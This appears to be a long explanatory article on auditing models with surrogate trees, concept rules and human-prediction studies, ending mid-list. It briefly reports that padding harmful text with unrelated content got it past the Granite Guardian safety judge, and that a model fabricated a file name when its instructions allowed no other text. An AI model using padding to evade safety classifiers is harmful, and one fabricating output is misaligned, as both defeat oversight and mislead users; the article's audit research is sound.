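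Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such an auditor needs. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold. The rule's error is the share of people in that region for whom it disagrees with the original model. The auditor wants to estimate the share of all explanations whose error exceeds a limit γ (gamma).

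To measure the error in a region, the auditor needs other people who fall inside it. If a region covers 2% of applicants, a sample of 20,000 contains about 400 people from it. If it covers one applicant in a million, the sample will probably contain nobody from it except the person who received the explanation, so the auditor couldn't tell if the company had made the explanation up.

Let λ now stand for the share of people in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing method that needs roughly

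1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the relative margin the auditor accepts around the limit γ, and ε₂ is the margin on the final share of bad explanations. With γ = 10%, ε₁ = 50% and λ = 2%, the second term is 20,000. With λ at one in a million, it is 400 million. They also prove that no method can do much better in general, because the required number always grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

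Regions tend to shrink quickly as the number of features grows. A region that spans half the applicants on each of 20 independent features covers about one applicant in a million. The paper also describes a simple model with d features where, at certain points, any straight-line explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a 3^(1−d) share of people. With 21 features, that share is about one person in 3.5 billion.

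The proof makes several assumptions that a reviewer should know:

- The auditor receives randomly drawn cases and can't choose them or query the model.
- The model sorts cases into two classes, and at least one feature varies continuously.
- The result concerns the worst case. For any auditing method, some model and set of explanations will defeat it at least a third of the time when there are too few cases.

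The result therefore doesn't mean every explanation is impossible to check. In the census experiments in *ReasonX*, Anchors, which explains a decision with a rule covering as many similar cases as possible, produced rules that covered 17% to 23% of people on average. An auditor could find plenty of cases to test a rule like that. The theorem also doesn't apply to Shapley values, because they don't come with a region or rule an auditor could test.

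Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, and perhaps to its training data. With query access, the auditor can generate applicants inside the region, so there is no longer a shortage of cases. If the rule and the original model agree on all of 300 realistic applicants generated at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rule's error on applicants of that kind is below about 1%, however small the region is.

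If the auditor can choose the cases and trust the explanations, the task can be much easier. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how an auditor can check whether a model uses a particular feature. For a model that adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off, one counterfactual is enough. The counterfactual shows the smallest change to a case that would reverse the decision. That change alters each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has no weight. Without explanations, the auditor could test random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature, but would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes 1% of decisions.

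Yadav and colleagues find that other combinations of model and explanation help the auditor less. If the original model is a decision tree and the company reveals the path behind each decision, the auditor may need as many queries as the tree has nodes.

The single-query result also depends on the company's honesty. An auditor can run a counterfactual through the model to confirm that it changes the decision, but one run can't show that no closer counterfactual exists. A company that wanted to hide its use of postcode could offer a more distant counterfactual that didn't change the postcode. To catch this, the auditor would have to test the effect of postcode directly.

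## Surrogates for models that read and write text

Suppose the insurer also uses a language model that reads customers' letters about accidents and decides whether to pay a claim or send it to an investigator. The manager wants a surrogate for this model too, but the basic recipe needs a table with one row per case and one column per feature, and the text of a letter isn't divided into features.

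### Where the recipe breaks

The simplest way to make columns is to use one for each word. But the column for "drinking" would be the same for "I had not been drinking" and "the other driver had been drinking". Customers can also express one idea as "drunk", "over the limit" or "smelled of alcohol", and a tree with eight leaves has too few questions to check for each. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) built word-based trees for Granite Guardian, a language model that flags harmful text. On seven data sets, the trees agreed with the model between 22% and 71% of the time.

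Text inputs are also open-ended. An analyst can invent a new applicant by changing the entries on a form, but combining words at random produces nonsense, and nobody can list every letter a customer might write.

The output may also be free text rather than a label. Two replies to a customer, for example, can mean the same thing but share hardly any words, so the analyst can't simply count matches. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that people can't list every output that would fit an explanation, which makes it hard even to check whether the model's actual output is one of them.

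### One decision, described by concepts

Analysts usually solve this by narrowing the task to one decision with a few possible answers, such as "pay" or "investigate". They then describe each letter using concepts a person can understand, such as "mentions a witness" or "gives two different dates". A person or a second language model records which concepts apply to each letter, and the analyst trains an ordinary decision tree to predict the original model's decisions from those records.

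This adds a source of error. If whoever fills in the table gets each concept right 90% of the time, and a path in the tree uses three concepts, all three are right for only about 73% of letters (0.9³, if the errors are independent). The tree also can't use a concept that nobody listed.

An analyst could ask a language model to read the whole collection and list the concepts that matter. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, found that this misses some features and blurs others together. They show the model two texts at a time instead and ask how they differ. A second request groups the answers into shared features, and a statistical model gives each text a score on each feature. If two texts' scores on a feature differ by Δ, it assumes

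P(the language model mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(it names the first text as stronger, if it mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

Here σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, γ is the language model's general tendency to mention that feature, and β is its bias towards whichever text comes first. With γ = −3, the language model mentions the feature for about 9% of pairs with equal scores and 50% of pairs whose scores differ by 3. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all 16 planted features that the researchers wanted to find.

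Readable concepts may explain only a small part of a model's decisions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had three language models choose the better of two answers in about 27,700 pairs, then used several methods to extract 32 features from the answers. The method that produced the most readable features had 18 whose descriptions also fit other pairs. All 32 of its features together predicted the choices with a score of only 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84 but produced at most six readable features.

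The readable features can still suggest areas for a reviewer to examine. On legal questions, for example, GPT-5.1 tended to mark down advice to sue or use surveillance technology, which Reddit users were more inclined to favour.

### Trees with a guarantee for BERT

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) narrowed the task enough to check every input. They studied four models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which are older language models that fill in missing words. Each sentence had the form "(blank) was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the decision was whether the model preferred "she" or "he" for the blank. Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 22 yes-or-no features and 360 possible sentences.

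The guarantee comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of sentences. The researchers set ε at 20% and δ at 10%, so they could be 90% confident of at least 80% fidelity.

Take trees with three questions, and suppose the analyst accepts up to ten mistakes on the sample. A tree that disagreed with the model on more than 20% of all sentences should make more than 55 mistakes on 277 random ones, so it would need extraordinary luck to make only ten. The sample has to be large enough to rule out such luck for every tree the program might have chosen. The paper gives the required size as

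m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| (k + 1) ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

where m is the number of sentences, k is the permitted number of mistakes and |H| is the number of possible trees, which the paper puts at 3²² for three questions. With k = 10, the result is 277. (One step in the proof uses a lower bound on m where it needs an upper one, but a direct calculation confirms the guarantee for this case.)

The guarantee was hardly necessary with only 360 sentences. In six of the 16 settings, the required sample was larger than the full set, so the program drew some sentences repeatedly. Across all 360 sentences, trees of up to ten questions disagreed with the models on average between 0.9% of the time, for the larger BERT model, and 5.6%, for the smaller RoBERTa model. The guarantee would be more useful for a template with a million sentences, because the required sample size depends on the number of possible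 trees, not on the number of sentences.

The paper also assumes that some permitted tree matches the model exactly. In practice, the analyst can check whether the program found a tree with at most k mistakes on the sample. If it didn't, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The trees confirmed an earlier finding that these models link occupations with gender. Occupation influenced the models' choice of pronoun more than birth period or place did, and "nurse, therefore she" accounted for half of the common rules the researchers extracted. "Industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" led to "he". These results come from one sentence pattern, and the models might treat a nurse differently in, say, a job reference.

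### Rules for a model that flags harmful text

Gajcin and colleagues let a language model find the concepts and then write the rules. Their original models were two "judges", language models that evaluate text. Both judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, label text as harmful or harmless. The method first explains single decisions:

1. A separate language model proposes concepts that would support each possible label.
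2. LIME finds the words that most influenced the judge.
3. A language model checks each concept against those words and drops any that they don't support.

In one example, someone asks how to cut the heads off fish they are cooking, and the judge wrongly labels the question harmful. The explanation is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". A reviewer can see the mistake and the context the judge should have given more weight.

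The method then merges thousands of such explanations. A program groups similar concepts, a language model generates possible shared names for each group, and a fact-checking program estimates how likely each original concept is to imply the new name. The method picks the name that covers the most concepts, merges the concepts whose estimated probability is above a threshold, and repeats. Errors can build up because each round multiplies the guaranteed probability by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, five rounds multiply it by about 0.59.

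The table shows how often the resulting rules and the word-based trees agreed with each judge.

| Data set | Granite Guardian, concept rules | Granite Guardian, word tree | LlamaGuard, concept rules | LlamaGuard, word tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
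| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

Concepts were clearly better for Granite Guardian. The word tree looks slightly better for LlamaGuard, but its F1 on XSTest was 0.08, against 0.66 for the concept rules, so it hardly ever identified what the judge flagged. The highest figures in the table are less impressive because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist almost entirely of harmful requests, and a rule that labelled every request harmful would do well on them.

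Removing the fact-checking step had large but inconsistent effects. Agreement with Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests fell from 99% to 0%, while agreement with LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod rose from 56% to 73%. The paper's two experiments also report different results for the full method on the same data, such as 83% and 74% agreement with Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod. A reviewer should therefore ask for several runs.

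When Gajcin and colleagues surrounded the OpenAIMod texts with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, but the rules' accuracy rose by 4. They count this robustness as a strength of the rules. For a surrogate it is a failure, because a manager who read the rules would not learn that padding can get harmful text past the judge.

The word DESPITE is also easy to misread. In the researchers' tests, a rule such as "harmful IF weapon request DESPITE video game context" applied only if the text contained the weapon request and at least one of the concepts after DESPITE, even though the wording makes the context sound optional.

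### Principles inferred from choices

Constitutional AI is a way to train language models with a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with pairs of texts and a record of which one somebody preferred, and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the choices. The choices can come from people or from another model. In symbols, they look for the constitution c that maximises

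agreement(original choices, choices made using c), with at most n principles in c

The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair and the choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often it gives the recorded choice, the opposite choice or no answer.
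5. The program drops principles that don't help or rarely apply, and keeps the n best.

The insurer could use this to summarise how a language model picks the better of two draft replies to a customer.

A high agreement rate may not be evidence for the principles, because a language model that simply picks the better answer often agrees with people anyway. On AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between answers, agreement was about the same with a constitution as without one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in the data, then used 324 pairs to find the principles and 324 to test them. GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed choices with a constitution and 34% without one. The principles clearly captured something about the data, although 61% is far from a full account. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions written by GPT-4o.

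The researchers also used single principles to look for biases. The principle "Provides a numbered list format" applied to only 12% of the AlpacaEval choices, but it matched 73% of those. They stress that a principle can match the choices without having caused them, and that several different constitutions may fit the choices equally well.

### Who applies the principles?

Suppose the constitution for the insurer's replies includes "prefer the shorter letter" and "prefer the letter that explains the decision". The two conflict whenever the explanation makes a letter longer, and a plain list doesn't settle which takes priority. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by applying the same principles with a language model, which could weigh them freely, and with a simple majority vote. On average over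 three data sets and six models, the language model matched 64.5% of the original choices and the vote matched 60.7%. The two methods agreed with each other on only 73.4%.

The language model may do better because it fills gaps in the list with its own preferences. Some of the agreement would then come from those preferences, which a manager reading the list won't see. Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both labelled a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which text it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when one model answered twice.

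Clifford and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones with examples of where they succeed and fail. The vote then matched 64.6% of the choices, the language model matched 65.5%, and their agreement with each other rose to 78.4%. Because the results are so close, the vote is the better surrogate for a reviewer, who can count the votes by hand.

A decision tree is a poor way to combine many principles, because even a simple rule like majority vote can require a large tree. The paper proves that a tree computing an exact majority vote over d principles, for odd d, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves, which is 1,024 for 21 principles.

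### Testing a written summary by prediction

A person or another language model has to apply a written summary before the analyst can measure its fidelity. The analyst can give them the summary and new letters, then count how often they correctly predict the original model's decisions.

The analyst also needs to know how well predictors do without the summary. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in which the predictor answers first without the explanation and then with it. The results without the explanation can change the conclusion. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), a language model distilled 62 rules from records of experts' decisions. Language models given the rules chose the right action 69.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% without any rules. The same knowledge written as program code reached 77% to 80% on three benchmarks, so part of the problem was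 how the models used the rules.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the manager's colleagues predict 70% of decisions correctly without a summary and 82% with it, the gain is 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%. A gain of zero means the summary didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled people.

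Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that 18 language models gave for their own decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features. The explanations improved these predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%, but between about 6% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women switched places.

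These tests used explanations of single decisions, but an analyst can test a global summary in the same way. Using language models as predictors costs little, but their accuracy doesn't show how well a manager would predict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors.

Gajcin and colleagues tested their rules with 18 staff from their organisation. Participants predicted 60% of the judge's decisions on XSTest when they saw the concept rules and 58% when they saw the word-based explanations. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either format helped. The concept rules' fidelity on that data set was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other, which would have limited even a participant who applied them perfectly.

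### When the writer supplies its own reasons

A language model asked to summarise the insurer's decisions could write "investigates vague accounts, new policies and missing receipts" without having seen a single decision, because its training data has plenty of material about insurance fraud. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people similarly gave plausible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with how they had chosen.

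A prediction test doesn't fully protect against this, because plausible reasons can predict decisions quite well. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell only from 34.2% to 31.2% for Qwen 3 models, and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The substitutes may also have been accurate, since models that give the same answer can have similar reasons.

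An analyst can measure how much the writer relies on its own assumptions by asking for a second summary from a writer that sees the letters but not the decisions. If colleagues correctly predict 82% of decisions with the real summary and 80% with the second, seeing the decisions made the summary only slightly more useful for prediction. Another good check is to reverse the decisions, as Findeis and colleagues did. If the writer still produces the same principles, it is supplying its own instead of drawing them from the decisions.

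The strongest check is to run the original model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program that looks for odd behaviour in language models, proposes a cause, edits the prompt and reruns the model. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range that the code doesn't use. After the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

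Each investigation involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong, and they rely only on the measured results. They also tried three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict the effect of an edit.

The insurer's analyst can do the same with letters. If the summary lists "no witness" as a reason to investigate, the analyst can add a witness to letters the model flagged for investigation and run the model on them again.

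### Models that act over many steps

The repair for text depends on isolating one decision, which is much harder if the original model is an agent that works through a task in many steps. Suppose the insurer's model can also search past claims, email garages, request documents and make payments. If a surrogate predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all the steps in a 20-step task right only about 36% of the time.

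The agent's decisions also depend on things that aren't in the letter. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that the recorded outcomes of past cases shifted the approval decisions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under every public policy tested. The insurer's agent might therefore treat two identical letters differently because its search returned different old claims. A surrogate trained only on letters can't represent this, so the analyst would have to add the retrieved outcomes to the table. Instructions also affect a model's output. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a model made up a file name because its instructions allowed "NO other text" in the response. Without that line, its response said the file was missing.

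Even a surrogate that perfectly predicts the agent's "pay or investigate" decision leaves out everything else the agent does. If the agent pays the right claims but sometimes emails a customer's medical records to a garage, the surrogate will still match its decision on every claim. The manager can list the actions that matter most, such as sending personal data outside the company, and ask for each to be checked separately. Rare actions hardly affect a surrogate's fidelity, so the analyst should search the agent's logs for them directly.

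## What non-experts understand and miss when they read explanations

Someone who has to approve a model needs four abilities. Studies of explanations often test one of these abilities but draw conclusions about another. Suppose a leaf of the insurer's surrogate tree classifies drivers under 25 with no recent claims as low risk.

- Understanding the explanation: the manager can work out that the tree rates a 22-year-old with no claims as low risk.
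- Predicting the original model: the manager can say how the model itself would rate that driver, which may not be how the tree does.
- Noticing the model's errors: the manager can tell when a rating is wrong. This takes knowledge from outside the model, such as claims records or experience with young drivers.
- Deciding whether to use the model: the manager approves it if it is better than the alternatives and refuses it if it isn't. A model with known errors may still be better than the company's present method.

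Many tests, including the main ones of extracted trees and MUSE explanations, stop at the first ability.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

The largest study of the other abilities used a model that people could read without a surrogate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The two versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

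In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

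The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them. People who saw the model's weights could have spotted the problem from them, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, had the same result.

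Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for why people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its prediction for the odd apartment. The weights might have distracted them from what was unusual about it, or they might have stuck too closely to the figure they had just worked out for the model. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting it. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask them to guess the model's prediction. The disadvantage came back, but it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which favours the distraction explanation.

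The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.25. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. It also did not change when the researchers labelled the black box a human expert.

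In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but the result fits the idea that too many numbers distract people.

### What slows a reader down

Eight weights are hard to use partly because there are so many, but explanations can be complex in ways other than length. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity in six experiments with rule sets. The rules described which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't answer from experience. They predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing a detail would alter the answer.

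New concepts slowed readers most. A concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, such as "risky driver" for anyone under 25 with a recent claim. Adding concepts could add about 20 seconds per question, compared with about 10 for making the rules longer and a few seconds at most for repeating the same condition in several rules. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept in full instead of defining it once and using its name. An analyst who introduces new terms to tidy a surrogate may therefore make it slower to read.

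People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about how a change in an applicant's details would affect the result than to make simple predictions, and they got the questions about changes wrong more often. Applicants ask this kind of question, such as whether a different car would lower their rating.

None of the kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited. They excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions. Some of those people were probably careless, but others may have found the rules too hard, and a manager who has the same trouble still has to make the decision.

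### Experts who trusted the charts

Training in machine learning does not remove the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each had a tool that showed global and local explanations, five as charts of Shapley values and six as the curves of an additive model. The researchers planted faults in the data and asked a question about each one. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any request for more tests.

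| Issue | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Someone had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38 | 4 |
| The data recorded education twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
| Someone had cut working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 |
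| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

On average they noticed fewer than three of the six, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a sharp peak in predicted income at 38. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another trusted the tool because it was publicly available.

In a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, half saw normal charts and half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the feature names, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

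People read the additive curves more accurately than the Shapley charts, and with less effort. An analyst choosing which to show a manager should probably start with the curves.

### Faults that nobody told them to look for

Kaur and colleagues at least asked about the part of the data that contained each fault, a hint that a manager usually doesn't have. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what difference a hint makes. They trained image models to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a text tag or a blurred background. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. The researchers told only one group that the model might rely on such cues.

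The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Highlighting and concept scores lowered its rating by a point, but only to the middle of the scale. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected it. The method can only score concepts that an analyst has named, so this result also depended on someone thinking of the cue in advance.

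The researchers' separate tests also showed false alarms, with some highlighting methods marking the text tag even when the model ignored it. A reviewer could reject a sound model for a fault it didn't have.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues the opposite, that some methods may be able to reveal unknown cues. However, it evaluates the methods themselves, and a reader can still miss a cue that is detectable in an explanation.

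### Asking the model questions

A manager could instead ask questions in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that translates each question into a short query, runs it on the model and its data, and puts the result into a prepared sentence. A user can ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, then ask how the predictions would change if those patients' weight rose, so the conversation also lets the user examine one group in depth.

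They tested it on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each person got five questions to answer with the program and five with a standard dashboard of charts. The healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with the program, and 92% of those answers were correct. With the dashboard they answered 75%, and 66% of those were correct. Overall, they got about 79% of the questions right with the program and 49% with the dashboard. The median time for both groups together fell from 159 seconds with the dashboard to 76 with the program.

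This is a large improvement in finding facts about a model. The questions had definite answers, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, and nobody had to judge whether a hospital should use the model. The program can also mistranslate a question. In a separate test on diabetes questions, the best version produced exactly the right query 77% of the time, and only 51% of the time for unfamiliar combinations of operations. Each reply restates the group and the change it refers to, and a manager should check that restatement before using the number.

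*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how 306 people judged ten loan applications. For each application, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. Each of the other four groups could also explore explanations through one interface: a dashboard, a chat with fixed choices, a version of that chat that steered people towards the features they had relied on, or a chat run by a language model.

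| | Advice only | Dashboard | Fixed chat | Steered chat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

Explanations made people more willing to follow the advice whether or not it was right. The gains from following correct advice and the losses from following wrong advice nearly cancelled out, and the differences in final accuracy were not significant. Every group did worse than the AI system alone. People who used the language model took the longest (62 minutes, compared with 22 for those with advice only) and were the most likely to abandon a correct answer.

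He et al. state in their abstract that conversation improved understanding, but they found no support for that hypothesis when they tested it. People who used the language model were worse at naming the features that mattered most than the other groups that received explanations.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 people closer to the insurer's manager, professionals who made decisions at work in fields such as marketing and operations. The participants predicted bicycle rentals with an explainable boosting machine that the researchers deliberately trained on too little data. Among other faults, it predicted more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw the model's curves and knew it was imperfect. Half could also question a language model, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers.

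The study measured three of the abilities separately. People answered 48% of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly, where guessing would get 20%. They identified the region where the model was badly wrong 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 35% of the answers on behaviour and 20% on errors. Yet their own predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They may have beaten it mainly because they knew that people cycle less in bad weather. An insurer's manager can't rely on such common knowledge for most of the features in the insurer's model.

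The chat made no significant difference to any of the three results, and people did not use it much. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this. With 42 people, however, the data are compatible with the chat lowering understanding by up to about 9 points or raising it by up to about 15. The study is preliminary and had no group without assistance.

Two studies of medical staff also show why self-reports are weak evidence. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which 30 healthcare professionals reported clearer understanding from a conversation, but the researchers did not compare it with a dashboard that offered the same explanations. In the other study, the trust that 223 dermatologists reported accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the system. People also may not slow down when an explanation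 is wrong. In a clinical experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants spent no longer on cases with incorrect explanations than on cases with correct ones.

### Does drill-down help?

None of these experiments compares a global summary alone with the same summary plus drill-down, and few studies seem to. The study by He and colleagues offered one global method and four local ones together, and both tools that Kaur and colleagues tested showed both kinds of explanation, so we can't tell from the results which part helped or misled people. The small study of trust among law students included a follow-up with exploration, but only six people took part.

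A proper test would give two groups the same surrogate tree of a model with a planted fault in one region, and let only one group drill down for more detail. It would measure how many people in each group found the fault and how often they reported faults in a sound model. If drill-down raised the share who found the fault from 30% to 50%, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Until somebody runs such a test, the main argument for drill-down is that a short global summary leaves out what happens in small subgroups, but this doesn't show that managers would find those subgroups.

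### Can human oversight replace explanations?

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group asked 30 AI experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, and 77% disagreed. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability* reprints the resulting article, which gives the arguments on both sides.

The majority mostly argued that oversight depends on explanations. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that people who can't see how a system reaches its conclusions end up rubber-stamping them. Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology company e& added that explanations also let the people affected by a decision challenge it, which an overseer inside the company can't do for them.

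Other panellists doubted that useful explanations are always possible. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become too complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute agreed with the majority that overseers need to understand a system, but said that where explanation isn't possible, strong oversight and knowledge of the field have to take its place.

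The experiments only partly support the majority. An overseer with no information about a model can't tell whether it uses postcode, so oversight can't simply replace explanation. But in the loan experiment, people who saw only the advice were the best at resisting it when it was wrong, which counts against the idea that explanations make oversight effective. The article's recommendations partly allow for this. They include training overseers in how AI systems fail, and comparing how often people reject a system's outputs in practice with how often they did in testing. An insurer could make this comparison without any explanation of the model. If staff overruled 8% of ratings in a trial and overrule 1% a year later, either the model has improved or the staff have stopped checking.

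### Faults a non-expert can be expected to find

Non-experts are most likely to notice a fault when it is visible in the explanation and they already have a reason to look for it. If the insurer's surrogate splits on postcode, a manager who has been told to watch for that will probably notice. The people who compared two versions of the religion model were in a similar position, because the explanations showed them the misleading words.

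Managers may also be good at spotting a mismatch between the model and the business. Ten of the 11 data scientists saw that a model from 1994 might not suit the present, and noticing this takes no skill in reading charts. An insurance manager who knows that electric cars cost more to repair can ask whether the training data included any. An effect that runs in the wrong direction is harder to spot, even on a familiar subject. The professionals in the bicycle study knew the model had faults but usually failed to identify where it was wrong.

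We can't reasonably expect a non-expert to find either a fault that has a plausible explanation, like the peak in income at 38, or an odd combination of features in one case that nobody has flagged. Careful reading also can't reveal a feature that the surrogate omits or replaces, as in the parking example.

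## How a manager can audit a model with a surrogate and selected cases

A manager who can't read a model's code can audit the model if an analyst runs the queries. The surrogate helps the manager choose what to inspect, but the evidence comes from the original model's decisions on real applicants and on altered copies of their records.

Take the lender whose model approved 9,000 of 10,000 new applications. Its surrogate tree agreed with the model on 92% of them, but on only 60% of the 500 from self-employed people. An audit could go as follows:

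1. The manager writes down the questions to answer and the behaviours that would be unacceptable.
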